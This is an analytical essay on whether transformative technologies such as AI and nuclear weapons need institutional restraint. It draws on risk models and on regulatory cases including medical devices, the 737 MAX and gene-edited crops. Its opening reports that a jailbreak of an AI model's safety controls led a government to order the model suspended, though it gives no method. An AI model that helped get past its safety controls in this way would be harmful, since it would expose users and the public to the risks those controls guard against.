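# Whether transformative technologies need institutional restraint

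## What the question asks

A few technologies, such as nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI), change how a whole society produces goods and services, who holds power in it and what dangers it faces. Governments, companies and scholars disagree about how much freedom the builders of such technologies should have. Some would let builders go ahead and correct mistakes as they find them. Others want an outside body with the power to slow, limit or stop the builders.

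In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic, an American AI company, disagreed over whether two of the company's new models should stay available. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. According to the company's account in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), officials believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safety controls. Anthropic answered that the flaw was minor and that other public models had the same ability. It also suspected that no company can yet make a model fully jailbreak-proof, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic still complied, and switched both models off for all users. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable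 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company considered the order disproportionate and would otherwise have kept the models running while it continued to repair flaws.

### Transformative technology and institutional restraint

A *transformative technology* changes production, power or risk across a whole society. Economists tend to use "transformative" more narrowly. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys models of "transformative AI", most of which are about automation extensive enough to change the rate of growth or labour's share of income. Nuclear weapons would barely meet that definition, since they mainly affected power and risk. A technology can meet the broader definition whether it is new or an improvement on an existing one.

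*Institutional restraint* is a rule or agreement that delays, limits or stops the development or use of a technology, and that some body has at least some power to enforce. That power separates it from a builder's private caution. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic spent thousands of hours testing its safety systems with the US government and the UK's AI safety body. This was still private caution, even though officials took part, because Anthropic kept the decision to release. The June order was institutional restraint because it gave that decision to someone else.

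*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives one reason why a careful builder's own judgement may not be enough. Let v be what society gains or loses from a technology. The builder's payoff is g(v), where g is a rising, convex function, so gains matter more to the builder than equal losses do. This could be because the builder captures an outsized share of the profits, or because other people bear much of the harm.

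Suppose a release has a 40 percent chance of gaining society 10 units and a 60 percent chance of losing it 10, and the builder feels all of a gain but only half of a loss. Society should expect to lose 2 units (4 minus 6), while the builder expects to gain 1 (4 minus 3), so even an honest and well-informed builder would go ahead. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume this gap between the builder and society rather than measuring it. It presumably shrinks where a disaster would ruin the builder too.

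People who argue for or against restraint often have just one form of it in mind. There are at least four:

- **Delaying.** In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It had no means of holding anyone to this, so the letter was a request for restraint and not an instance of it.
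- **Capping.** The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a monthly ceiling on the risk that an AI developer may run. Koh and Sanguanmoo's own remedy is a speed limit, a cap on how far a builder may scale a technology up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in.
- **Steering.** A rule can change the direction of work and leave its pace alone. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI laboratory that must put more of its computing power into safety. If the laboratory takes that power from its customers and leaves its research on stronger models untouched, every new capability still arrives on its original date.
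- **Forbidding.** The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapon with no end date. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), keeps the word "restraint" for decisions of this sort, to withhold a technology indefinitely, and treats delay as something milder. The definition above covers both.

Any of these can apply to research, development or deployment. The June order dealt with access to finished models, which is deployment, while the 2023 letter was aimed at training, which is development. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) proposed a limit at the earliest stage, research. He wanted people to give up pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, arguing that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining and anyone can copy them. An early limit is therefore harder to undo by copying, but it also removes the harmless uses of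 the knowledge along with the dangerous ones.

### Three readings of "requires"

The claim that transformative technologies require restraint can be a forecast that disaster is likely without it. It can be a judgement about expected value, that restraint gives the best average result when each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. Or it can be a claim of right, that people endangered by a technology are entitled to a say in whether they face that danger. Much of the disagreement comes from people defending one of these claims and attacking another.

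The expected-value claim can be true even when the forecast is false. Suppose a release carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would lose society 1,000 units of value, and six months of further testing would halve that chance but lose 2 units. Testing would prevent an average loss of 5 units, so it is worth requiring, even though there is a 99 percent chance that nothing would go wrong without it. If the delay lost 8 units instead, testing would not be worth requiring, even though the danger would be the same. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* summarises a more general result in favour of delay by Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that gradual adoption of a transformative technology may be best for society when its harms are uncertain and its adopters do not bear all of them.

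Someone can also accept the forecast and still oppose the proposed restraint. A rule may be necessary but not sufficient, or it may bind only careful actors. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower racing to build advanced AI. A monthly risk ceiling in the leading country lowers that country's own probability of causing a catastrophe but raises the world's, because the slowdown comes late, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. The inputs are assumptions taken from a scenario, so the result does not establish that real ceilings would backfire. It does show that a particular restraint could make things worse even if disaster is likely without restraint.

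The claim of right does not depend on either of the others. A person may think a proposed reactor is safe and worth building and still hold that the town downwind should vote on it. If the town votes yes, respecting the right slows nothing down. Conversely, an expert agency might impose the restraint with the best expected outcome but violate the right by not consulting anyone. The hard part is deciding who counts as exposed. A map can show who is exposed to a reactor, but a technology that could harm the whole world exposes foreigners and people not yet born, and no existing vote includes them.

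The readings need different evidence. A high estimate of the danger supports the forecast directly, but it does not settle the expected-value question until someone has also estimated the harm from delay. Anthropic made an expected-value argument when it complained about the June order, weighing a limited flaw against the withdrawal of a product that hundreds of millions of people used. When nobody can supply the numbers, people fall back on either the precautionary principle (uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off preventing it) or permissionless innovation (builders may proceed, and society deals with harms as they appear).

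### Risk per month and risk per step

Whether slowing a technology down makes anyone safer depends on how its danger accumulates. The standard tool is the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month. Over a year, this adds up to a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of getting through the year without a catastrophe is e^(−0.12), about 0.89, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. It is below 12 percent because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once, so each month's 1 percent applies only to the cases in which it has not already happened. The gap widens with time. Over ten years at the same rate, the cumulative hazard is 1.2, while the probability of catastrophe is about 70 percent.

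If the annual hazard of catastrophe stays constant, however small, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. At a tenth of a percent a year, its probability passes 60 percent within a thousand years. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state that long-run survival is possible only if the hazard summed over all future time is finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer.

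Danger can build up in two ways. *State risk* grows the longer a technology stays at a given level. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example that if nobody can deflect an asteroid, a collision by 2030 is more probable than one by 2029. *Transition risk*, also called step risk, comes with each advance to a new level, whatever the speed. Training an AI model more powerful than any before it carries this risk if the danger lies in properties that nobody can know until the model exists.

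Suppose that living with a technology at its present level carries a hazard of 0.01 a month (the state risk), and that moving to the next level adds a one-time hazard of 0.05 (the transition risk). If a society moves after one year, its cumulative hazard by the end of the move is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, which is a probability of about 16 percent. If it moves after two years, the state risk doubles to 0.24 while the transition risk stays at 0.05, so the total is 0.29, or about 25 percent.

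If F is the level of the technology, h(F) the state hazard at that level, and k(F) the transition hazard per unit of advance, then the hazard at any moment is h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt. Integrating the second term over time gives the integral of k(F) dF, which doesn't involve time, so the total transition hazard depends on how far the technology advances and not on how fast.

The most important reply from advocates of slowing down is that people can use the extra time. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later hazard of both kinds, and a year of it at the ordinary rate cuts them to about 36 percent of what they would have been. If the research in the example starts at the beginning of the extra year, that year still raises the cumulative hazard, from 0.17 to about 0.21, because the step's hazard was small to begin with. If the step had carried a hazard of 0.5,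 the year would have cut the total from 0.62 to about 0.37. So the case for waiting depends on the transition risk being large and the research being productive. Gan got the 36 percent figure by fitting the rate of learning to a target in the AI Futures Project's scenario, not by measuring it.

Another reply is that haste may itself be dangerous. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a blog post, quotes a passage on *Existential Risk and Growth* to the effect that faster growth does increase transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. For instance, if the hazard rose with the square of the pace, spreading the same advance over twice the time would halve the total transition risk. A society that stops for good also avoids the later steps altogether, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, though it continues to face the state risk of wherever it stopped.

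The size of each kind of risk remains a matter of judgement. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, he thinks the state risks of a world before advanced AI are low compared with the risk of the transition to it, so he does not welcome fast progress in computer hardware. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of their paper, start from the risky technologies that already exist. They argue that stagnation is not safe while these exist, and that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero.

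### From Butler to Joy

The dispute is much older than the mathematics. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a newspaper a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were evolving far faster than living things and would come to rule people, and that people should destroy them while they still could. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has done so. Butler was partly joking, but Joy, who was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems when he wrote his essay, was serious. He singled out robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products could copy themselves. He also thought that small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that a nuclear weapon needs. He rejected building defences because he thought they would be at least as dangerous as the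 threat. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, on the model of the American decision to give up biological weapons and the 1972 convention banning them.

Joy admitted that verification would be difficult, especially where forbidden work is hard to tell from legitimate work. The 1972 convention he used as a model was weaker than he acknowledged, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Replies came within weeks, including *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on the subject. Two decades later, Maas found that the historical record supports Joy's hope more than critics assume, since states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. He added that several conditions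 that helped in past cases, such as a long development period with no profitable product along the way, are weak or missing for AI.

Before he published, Joy had heard another reply from his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy accepted that each advance might be small and sensible on its own. But he feared that these steps would add up to great power, and that the last one, to machines or organisms that copy themselves out of control, could come suddenly.

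## How incremental improvements differ from new kinds of technology

In his reply to Joy, Hillis assumes that a technology stays familiar if it changes in small steps. Whether it does depends on what counts as a small step. Innovation researchers have distinguished improvements from new kinds of technology in several ways, usually to explain why companies fail or why economies grow, so their categories need some adapting to identify inventions that might hurt people.

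### Three ways to draw the line

The management scholars Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, classify innovations by what they do to design knowledge. A product has components, such as the blade, motor and housing of a room fan, and an architecture, meaning the way the components work together. A company needs to understand both, and an innovation can make either kind of knowledge obsolete. That gives four types, shown here with Henderson and Clark's own examples:

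| | Components keep their basic design concepts | Components get new design concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Links between components stay the same** | Incremental: a better blade or a stronger motor in a ceiling fan | Modular: a digital dialling device in place of an analogue one in a telephone |
| **Links between components change** | Architectural: a portable fan, for a company that makes ceiling fans | Radical: central air conditioning |

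Henderson and Clark add that these types of innovation differ by degree. They are most interested in the architectural type because it harms companies that don't anticipate it. Xerox had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, and the small copiers that its competitors were selling in the mid-1970s needed little new science. Yet Xerox took almost eight years to answer them and lost half its market share in that time. Henderson and Clark also studied the industry that makes machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon wafers. They counted four waves of architectural innovation, and a newcomer took the lead each time.

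Their explanation applies to safety as well as profits. Engineers can see that a radical innovation requires them to learn something new, but when the parts are familiar, they tend to believe they understand the whole. When a company moves from ceiling fans to portable ones, its motor and blade designers keep discussing the same things as before, and they may not realize these are the wrong things to discuss until the design fails.

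In *The lever of riches*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes *macroinventions*, which are radically new ideas with no clear precedent, from *microinventions*, which are small steps that improve, adapt or make cheaper a technique already in use. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was a macroinvention in this sense, and the engineers who reduced its coal consumption over the following decades were making microinventions.

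In *Zero to One*, the investor Peter Thiel divides progress into horizontal, which means copying things that work (going "from 1 to n"), and vertical, which means doing something new (going "from 0 to 1"). LeadershipNow's *Are We Too Busy Competing to do Anything New?* (2014) quotes his example, in which someone who has one typewriter makes horizontal progress by building 100 and vertical progress by building a word processor. Thiel was advising founders, and he wanted them to find a market that nobody else was serving. His distinction doesn't easily cover a better typewriter, which is neither a copy nor a new kind of thing, although much of engineering consists of such improvements.

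The word processor shows how far the three schemes can diverge. Thiel counts it as a leap from nothing. Its position on Henderson and Clark's grid depends on the company making it. For a typewriter maker it was radical, because screens, memory and software replaced nearly everything the company knew. For a computer maker, which already had the screen, the keyboard and the processor, it was closer to an incremental product. A historian using Mokyr's terms would probably call the computer the macroinvention and the word processor one of its many later refinements. These classifications are compatible because Thiel's is about markets, Henderson and Clark's is about a company's design knowledge, and Mokyr's is about historical importance. But readers can learn little about an invention's dangers from the word "radical" until the writer explains which of these is meant.

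### Measuring novelty

Economists have tried to replace such judgements with a measurement. The obvious method is to count how often later patents cite an earlier one. But the US patent office did not record citations consistently until after 1947, and citations depend on what inventors and examiners know about and choose to mention, according to a summary of the research by the American Economic Association. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) compared the wording of patents instead. They looked for patents that differ from earlier ones, which suggests a new idea, and resemble later ones, which suggests that other inventors took it up.

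The calculation gives more weight to words that were rare in earlier patents, since a new term is better evidence of a new idea than a common one. It then scores each patent's similarity to every patent from the preceding five years, and the sum of those scores is the patent's backward similarity. The same sum for the following ten years is its forward similarity. A patent's importance is its forward similarity divided by its backward similarity, and the patents with the highest ratios count as breakthroughs.

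Suppose one patent has a backward similarity of 20 and a forward similarity of 60, giving it an importance of 3. A routine patent in a busy field might score 60 on both, and an eccentric patent that nobody follows might score 20 on both, so each would have an importance of 1. Difference from the past is therefore not enough to make a patent a breakthrough on this measure. Kelly and colleagues used the results to build an index of innovation from 1840 onwards. Its peaks come from electrical and transport inventions in the 1880s, from chemical and electrical ones between the world wars, and from computing and communications since 1980, which is roughly what a historian would expect.

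The index depends on a subjective choice about how to turn words into numbers. In *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics*, Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested several language-processing models against the judgements of experts and non-experts about which patents are similar. They caution that a badly chosen model can distort the results. The method also covers only what people patent, and US law has barred patents on nuclear weapons since 1946.

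The larger problem for anyone deciding whether to restrain a technology is timing, because a patent filed in 2026 will not have its full ten-year score until 2036. On the day of filing, the future breakthrough and the eccentric failure in the example both have a backward similarity of 20, so they look the same. If a regulator waited for confirmation, other inventors would already have spent a decade building on the technology.

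That delay affects only half of the measure. The backward half is available at once, and it matters more for safety because an invention can be dangerous whether or not anyone later imitates it. But it measures differences in wording, which can be large when a patent application describes a familiar machine in unfamiliar language, and small even when what the machine does has changed greatly.

### The objection that everything has ancestors

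The historian George Basalla argued in *The Evolution of Technology* that new artefacts come from existing ones by small variations, according to Alan Dix's summary in the blog post *books* (2012). One of Basalla's examples is the transistor, which he traced back to the crystal detectors of early radio sets. If he is right, no technology is wholly new, and a rule that covered only wholly new inventions would never apply.

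The first atomic bombs combined older technologies with a new source of energy. The Hiroshima bomb used a gun barrel, a centuries-old technology, to fire one piece of uranium into another. The high explosives in the Nagasaki bomb were also developed from earlier ones. But the energy came from nuclear fission, which chemists had discovered only in December 1938. Nobody could have predicted from centuries of experience with explosives that a bomb would leave radioactive material drifting downwind. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls predicted this in 1940 using nuclear physics.

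Dix criticizes Basalla for looking at components in isolation and neglecting what happens when people combine them. The economist W. Brian Arthur's account in *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009) fits the bomb better. In his view, new technologies arise when people recombine existing building blocks or, occasionally, use a newly discovered phenomenon. Technologies made either way still descend from earlier ones, but they can behave in ways that none of their ancestors did.

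Basalla may well be right about where inventions come from, but an invention's origins aren't enough to predict its effects. His thesis does point to a problem for anyone writing rules about novelty. Regulators need legal tests that work even though builders can always cite a predecessor, and opponents some way in which the technology differs from it.

### Whether experience still predicts behaviour

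For questions of risk, the important distinction is whether experience with earlier versions predicts how the next one will behave. An *incremental innovation* here is an improvement to a known design whose behaviour people can predict from that experience. A *genuinely novel innovation* is either a new kind of technology or a change, even one that looks small, that takes a known technology outside the range in which experience predicts its behaviour.

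Henderson and Clark describe a carmaker that, in the 1970s, used its traditional methods to design an engine hood in a new high-strength steel that allowed thinner, lighter panels. During testing, the hoods resonated with the engine's vibrations. The old methods had always worked with ordinary steel, but nobody quite knew why, so nobody could have predicted where they would stop working. A faulty hood would have done little harm, and the company found the problem before it sold any.

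A nuclear reactor gives a more exact example. Engineers describe its chain reaction by the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k stays constant, a burst of N neutrons becomes N × k^n after n generations. If a burst starts with 1,000 neutrons and k = 0.99, about 366 remain after 100 generations and almost certainly none after 1,000. At k = 1.01, the burst grows to about 2,700 neutrons after 100 generations and about 21 million after 1,000. A 2 percent rise in k therefore turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows until something, such as a control rod or the heating of the fuel, brings k back down.

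Someone who had only watched bursts fade at k = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 would have noticed each one fading a little more slowly than the last. Projecting that trend by eye would not suggest an explosion of neutrons two steps later, but someone with the right theory could predict it from the same observations. Below k = 1, each neutron from an outside source leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, including itself, which is 50 at k = 0.98 and 100 at k = 0.99. The reciprocals of those totals are 0.02 and 0.01, and a straight line through them reaches zero at k = 1. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago used measurements of this kind to predict correctly which layer of graphite and uranium would start the first self-sustaining chain reaction, even though the reactor was a wholly new kind of machine.

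A reactor also has a less obvious threshold between k = 1 and k = 1.01. In a reactor that runs on uranium-235, about 0.65 percent of the neutrons appear late, typically after several seconds, while the rest, called prompt neutrons, appear almost immediately. At k = 1.003, the prompt neutrons alone give a factor of 1.003 × 0.9935, or about 0.996. The reaction cannot grow without the late neutrons, so power rises slowly enough for an operator to respond. At k = 1.01, the prompt neutrons alone give a factor of about 1.003, and power can multiply many times over within a second. An operator who had only seen k between 1.000 and 1.005 would have learned that power rises slowly, which is correct in that range but badly wrong at 1.01.

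Theory can therefore stand in for experience if it is good enough, but the American hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s show how hard it is to know whether it is. Mike, the first large device, exploded in November 1952. It was the size of a building and had no real predecessor. According to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history written for the US defence department, Mike's designers expected a yield of about 10 megatons, with an outside possibility of 50, and the actual yield was 10.4. Castle Bravo, tested in March 1954, used a new kind of fuel and was a step towards a version that an aircraft could carry. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives its predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and its actual yield as 15. The prediction was almost right for the unprecedented device but too low by a factor of about two for its successor.

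The usual explanation is that the designers treated lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in Bravo's fuel, as inert. A fast neutron can split lithium-7, releasing tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily, and another neutron that can produce more tritium. The explanation is plausible because this reaction was poorly understood. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, note that the known size of the effect grew more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

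Bates and Chadwick also say that the account is false. When they and their colleagues at Los Alamos ran modern calculations, they found that lithium-7 had added little to Bravo's yield, and a separate check at the Livermore laboratory gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick can only speculate about the cause of the designers' error, perhaps a mistake in modelling materials under extreme pressure, and they accept that nobody may ever fully understand it. Bravo is therefore no longer a good example of one wrong assumption that a more careful reviewer might have caught. But some of the best-informed people in the world still made a large error one step beyond a success, and nobody has found the reason in the seventy years since.

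The designers knew that their best estimate might be wrong. At the request of the scientists running the test, they had also calculated an upper limit, a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The actual yield of 15 megatons was below that limit. Safety plans for people were based on the upper limit, and those for equipment on the most likely yield. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion, and Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have saved lives.

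Fallout from the Bravo nuclear test reached several inhabited atolls downwind within hours and overexposed about 665 people. The unexpectedly high yield made this worse, but Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a Bravo of the predicted size would have contaminated the same islands. Before the earlier Mike test, when nobody knew how fallout from so large an explosion would behave, the test force moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. It then measured puzzlingly little fallout. The people of Rongelap stayed at home for Bravo, and the planners may have relied too much on the reassuring result from Mike.

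### The opposite inferences

People who agree that a technology is novel still disagree about how to respond to it. Some see novelty as a reason to hurry, because they expect new kinds of technology to bring the largest gains. In an earlier version of their paper, Kelly and colleagues found that their index of breakthroughs strongly predicted productivity. Thiel goes further and holds that the world can become better only if it changes dramatically, according to *Book Summary*, a chapter-by-chapter account of *Zero to One*. Mokyr instead credits microinventions with most gains in productivity, but he also thinks that small improvements would eventually run out without new ideas to work on. If he is right, a society that had blocked Newcomen's engine would also have lost every later improvement to it.

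The evidence for these gains comes from a favourable sample, because the index of breakthroughs includes a patent only if later inventors built on it. The index therefore cannot be used to estimate the value of the average unprecedented invention, and a regulator looking at a new proposal doesn't know whether later inventors will build on it.

Others see novelty as a reason to hold back, because trial and error makes most technologies safer over time and a new kind of technology has had no trials. But disasters are also a selected sample. Mike and Fermi's reactor both did roughly what their builders expected. Novelty reliably widens the range of outcomes that a careful person has to allow for, as the gap between Bravo's most likely yield and its upper limit did. That range can include large benefits as well as large harms, so the case for going ahead and the case for holding back can both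 be sound for the same invention. Choosing between them depends on whether anyone can repair the damage from a bad surprise, and whether the people who stand to gain are also the ones at risk. The people of Rongelap, for example, had to leave their island after Bravo, a test from which the weapon designers learned a great deal.

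## How regulators decide whether something is new

People can always dispute whether a technology is new, because builders can cite a predecessor and opponents can cite a difference. Many laws therefore use a substitute criterion that officials can check, such as how closely a product resembles one already on sale, how a breeder altered a plant, or how much computing went into an AI model. The result usually determines how much evidence the builder must produce before going ahead.

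These stand-ins can lead regulators to treat something new as familiar, which exposes users to dangers that nobody has looked for. Regulators can also mistake something familiar for new, and people then go without it while its maker pays for tests that may reveal nothing useful.

### Medical devices and their ancestors

Since 1976, US law has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a high-risk device is supposed to get premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by showing, usually with clinical trials, that the device is reasonably safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices that need any review take a lighter route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker files a notification at least 90 days before selling the device and names a "predicate", an earlier device legally on the market. FDA staff then decide whether the two are "substantially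 equivalent".

The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) gives the definition of equivalence that Congress adopted in 1990. A new device must have the same intended use as an older one, called the predicate. It must also have either the same technological characteristics or different ones that, on the maker's evidence, leave it as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety. If FDA staff find the two equivalent, the maker can sell the new device on the same terms as the old one. A device with no suitable predicate goes automatically into the high-risk class, and its maker must seek full approval or ask the agency to reclassify it.

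Few devices end up subject to that default. The Institute of Medicine found that nearly all 510(k) submissions for devices with new technological characteristics succeeded. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) reports that 98 percent of the devices that need review before sale go through the 510(k) process.

The weakness of comparing a new device with an earlier one, its predicate, is that the predicate may have been cleared only by the same kind of comparison, and so on back to products sold before 1976, which nobody had individually evaluated. Suppose reviewers cannot detect a rise of 10 percent or less in a device's failure rate, and each new device is 10 percent worse than its predicate. After ten clearances, a failure rate of 1 percent a year would have risen to about 2.6 percent (1 × 1.1^10), although each device looked as safe as its predicate to reviewers. Comparing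 the latest device with the original would expose the change, but the law does not require it.

The best-known failure involved artificial hips in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the FDA cleared one of them, DePuy's ASR XL, in 2008. Its surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Critics call this kind of comparison a "split predicate". In Henderson and Clark's terms, the hip was closer to an architectural innovation, which arranges familiar parts in a new way.

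*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), by Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg, found 95 devices in the implant's ancestry, which went back to three metal hips from before 1976. Makers had voluntarily withdrawn all three long before 2008, because patients who received them needed repeat surgery far more often than patients with other hips. The three hips could still serve as predicates. As the head of the FDA's device centre explained in 2012, the agency had to accept an eligible predicate unless the agency itself or a court had ordered it off the market.

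DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide. In 2013 its parent company, Johnson & Johnson, agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle with some 8,000 American patients who had needed their implants replaced. Ardaugh and his colleagues think a clinical trial might have caught the problem, since Australia's national joint registry showed a higher rate of repeat surgery after only nine months. But the registry was following far more patients than most trials can recruit, so a small trial could easily have missed the problem.

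The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine to review the whole 510(k) route. In 2011, the institute's committee concluded that the process could not be turned into an evaluation of safety as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device, and it recommended a replacement. FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported that both the agency and the industry disagreed. The committee also said it didn't believe there was a public-health crisis. Old devices had at least some record of use in hospitals. The committee found no data showing whether the process helped or hindered innovation.

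The hip case is stronger evidence against using 510(k) for high-risk devices than against 510(k) as a whole. These implants were high-risk, and Congress had left them on the lighter route in 1976 as a temporary compromise. In 1990 it told the FDA to finish moving such devices to full approval. The agency still had not done so by December 2012, and it did not require full approval for metal-on-metal hips until 2016. But Redberg thought the problem was wider, and warned in an interview with UCSF (2013) that many other devices had reached patients without clinical data. Designs that makers had recalled are still among the ancestors of hips cleared as recently as 2020.

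### The Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner needs a type certificate, which records a regulator's finding that the design meets safety standards. To change a certified design, a manufacturer can apply to amend the existing certificate by filing a description of the changes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then compares the changed aircraft with the certified one. It requires a new certificate only if the changes are so extensive that it would have to investigate substantially the entire aircraft again. Under an amended certificate, areas that change significantly must meet the latest standards, though the FAA may grant exceptions where an update would be impractical or add little safety. Unaffected areas can stay on older standards. The FAA delegates much of the detailed checking to employees of the manufacturer.

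The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2012 Boeing applied to amend that certificate to cover the MAX, which had larger engines mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres these engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the early design, MCAS acted only when sensors detected both a steep angle to the oncoming air and high acceleration, which normally happens only in extreme turns. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees and dropped the acceleration condition. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS repeatedly.

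Safety engineers classify each possible failure by its worst plausible effect. A "major" failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one no more than about once in a billion. No single fault may be able to cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had omitted the other alarms that a faulty angle sensor would set off at the same time. A catastrophic classification would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor.

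The House transportation committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) describes a 2013 Boeing meeting at which staff worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s had. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. The label could save Boeing money, because the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. The FAA also let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

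Faulty sensor data activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The US grounded the MAX for 20 months. In 2021 Boeing agreed to a settlement of about $2.5 billion with the US Justice Department, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for training about the expansion of MCAS. (A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.)

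The official inquiries give only partial support to the view that the FAA should have treated the whole aircraft as new. A special committee appointed by the US transportation secretary reported in 2020 that a new certificate would not necessarily have made the MAX safer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function, and that FAA specialists did not know enough about it. The panel recommended that regulators look at how each change affects the aircraft as a whole. A new certificate would have required Boeing to re-examine many parts that worked well, and would have revealed the problem with MCAS only if someone had described the software accurately and checked the assumption about pilots.

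### Crops and the method that made them

Medical and aviation regulators at least agree that they should compare the finished product. For crops, a rule can be based on the *product*, meaning the plant and its traits, or on the *process*, meaning how the breeder made it. The choice became more important with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, because it can produce the same plant that a conventional breeder might have found by luck.

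Since 1986, the American principle has been to regulate products by their characteristics and risks. But as the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) explains, US agencies apply it through older laws, and the agriculture department's authority covers plant pests, meaning organisms that can harm plants. Its rules apply to a genetically engineered organism that contains material from a plant pest, or that officials judge likely to be a plant pest. Breeders have often used *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants, to carry genes into a crop. Although the system is meant to regulate products by their characteristics, many engineered crops therefore come under the rules because of the technology used to make them, as Duane Morris' *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026) points out.

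A developer who is unsure can file an "Am I Regulated?" inquiry with the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). This step is voluntary, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If APHIS answers no, its biotechnology rules do not apply. If it answers yes, the developer must get a permit, or in simpler cases notify the agency, before moving the plant between states or growing it in an open field. The developer can petition APHIS to end these controls. APHIS then compares the plant with an unmodified counterpart and invites public comment. It must lift the controls if it finds that the plant is not a plant pest.

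In 2016 APHIS decided that a CRISPR-edited mushroom that browned more slowly was outside its rules because it contained no DNA from a plant pest. But a soybean that produces cow's milk proteins has to go through a petition. The most obvious concern is that people with milk allergies might eat the soybean, which has nothing to do with plant pests. That concern falls to the FDA, whose consultation process for foods from engineered plants is voluntary.

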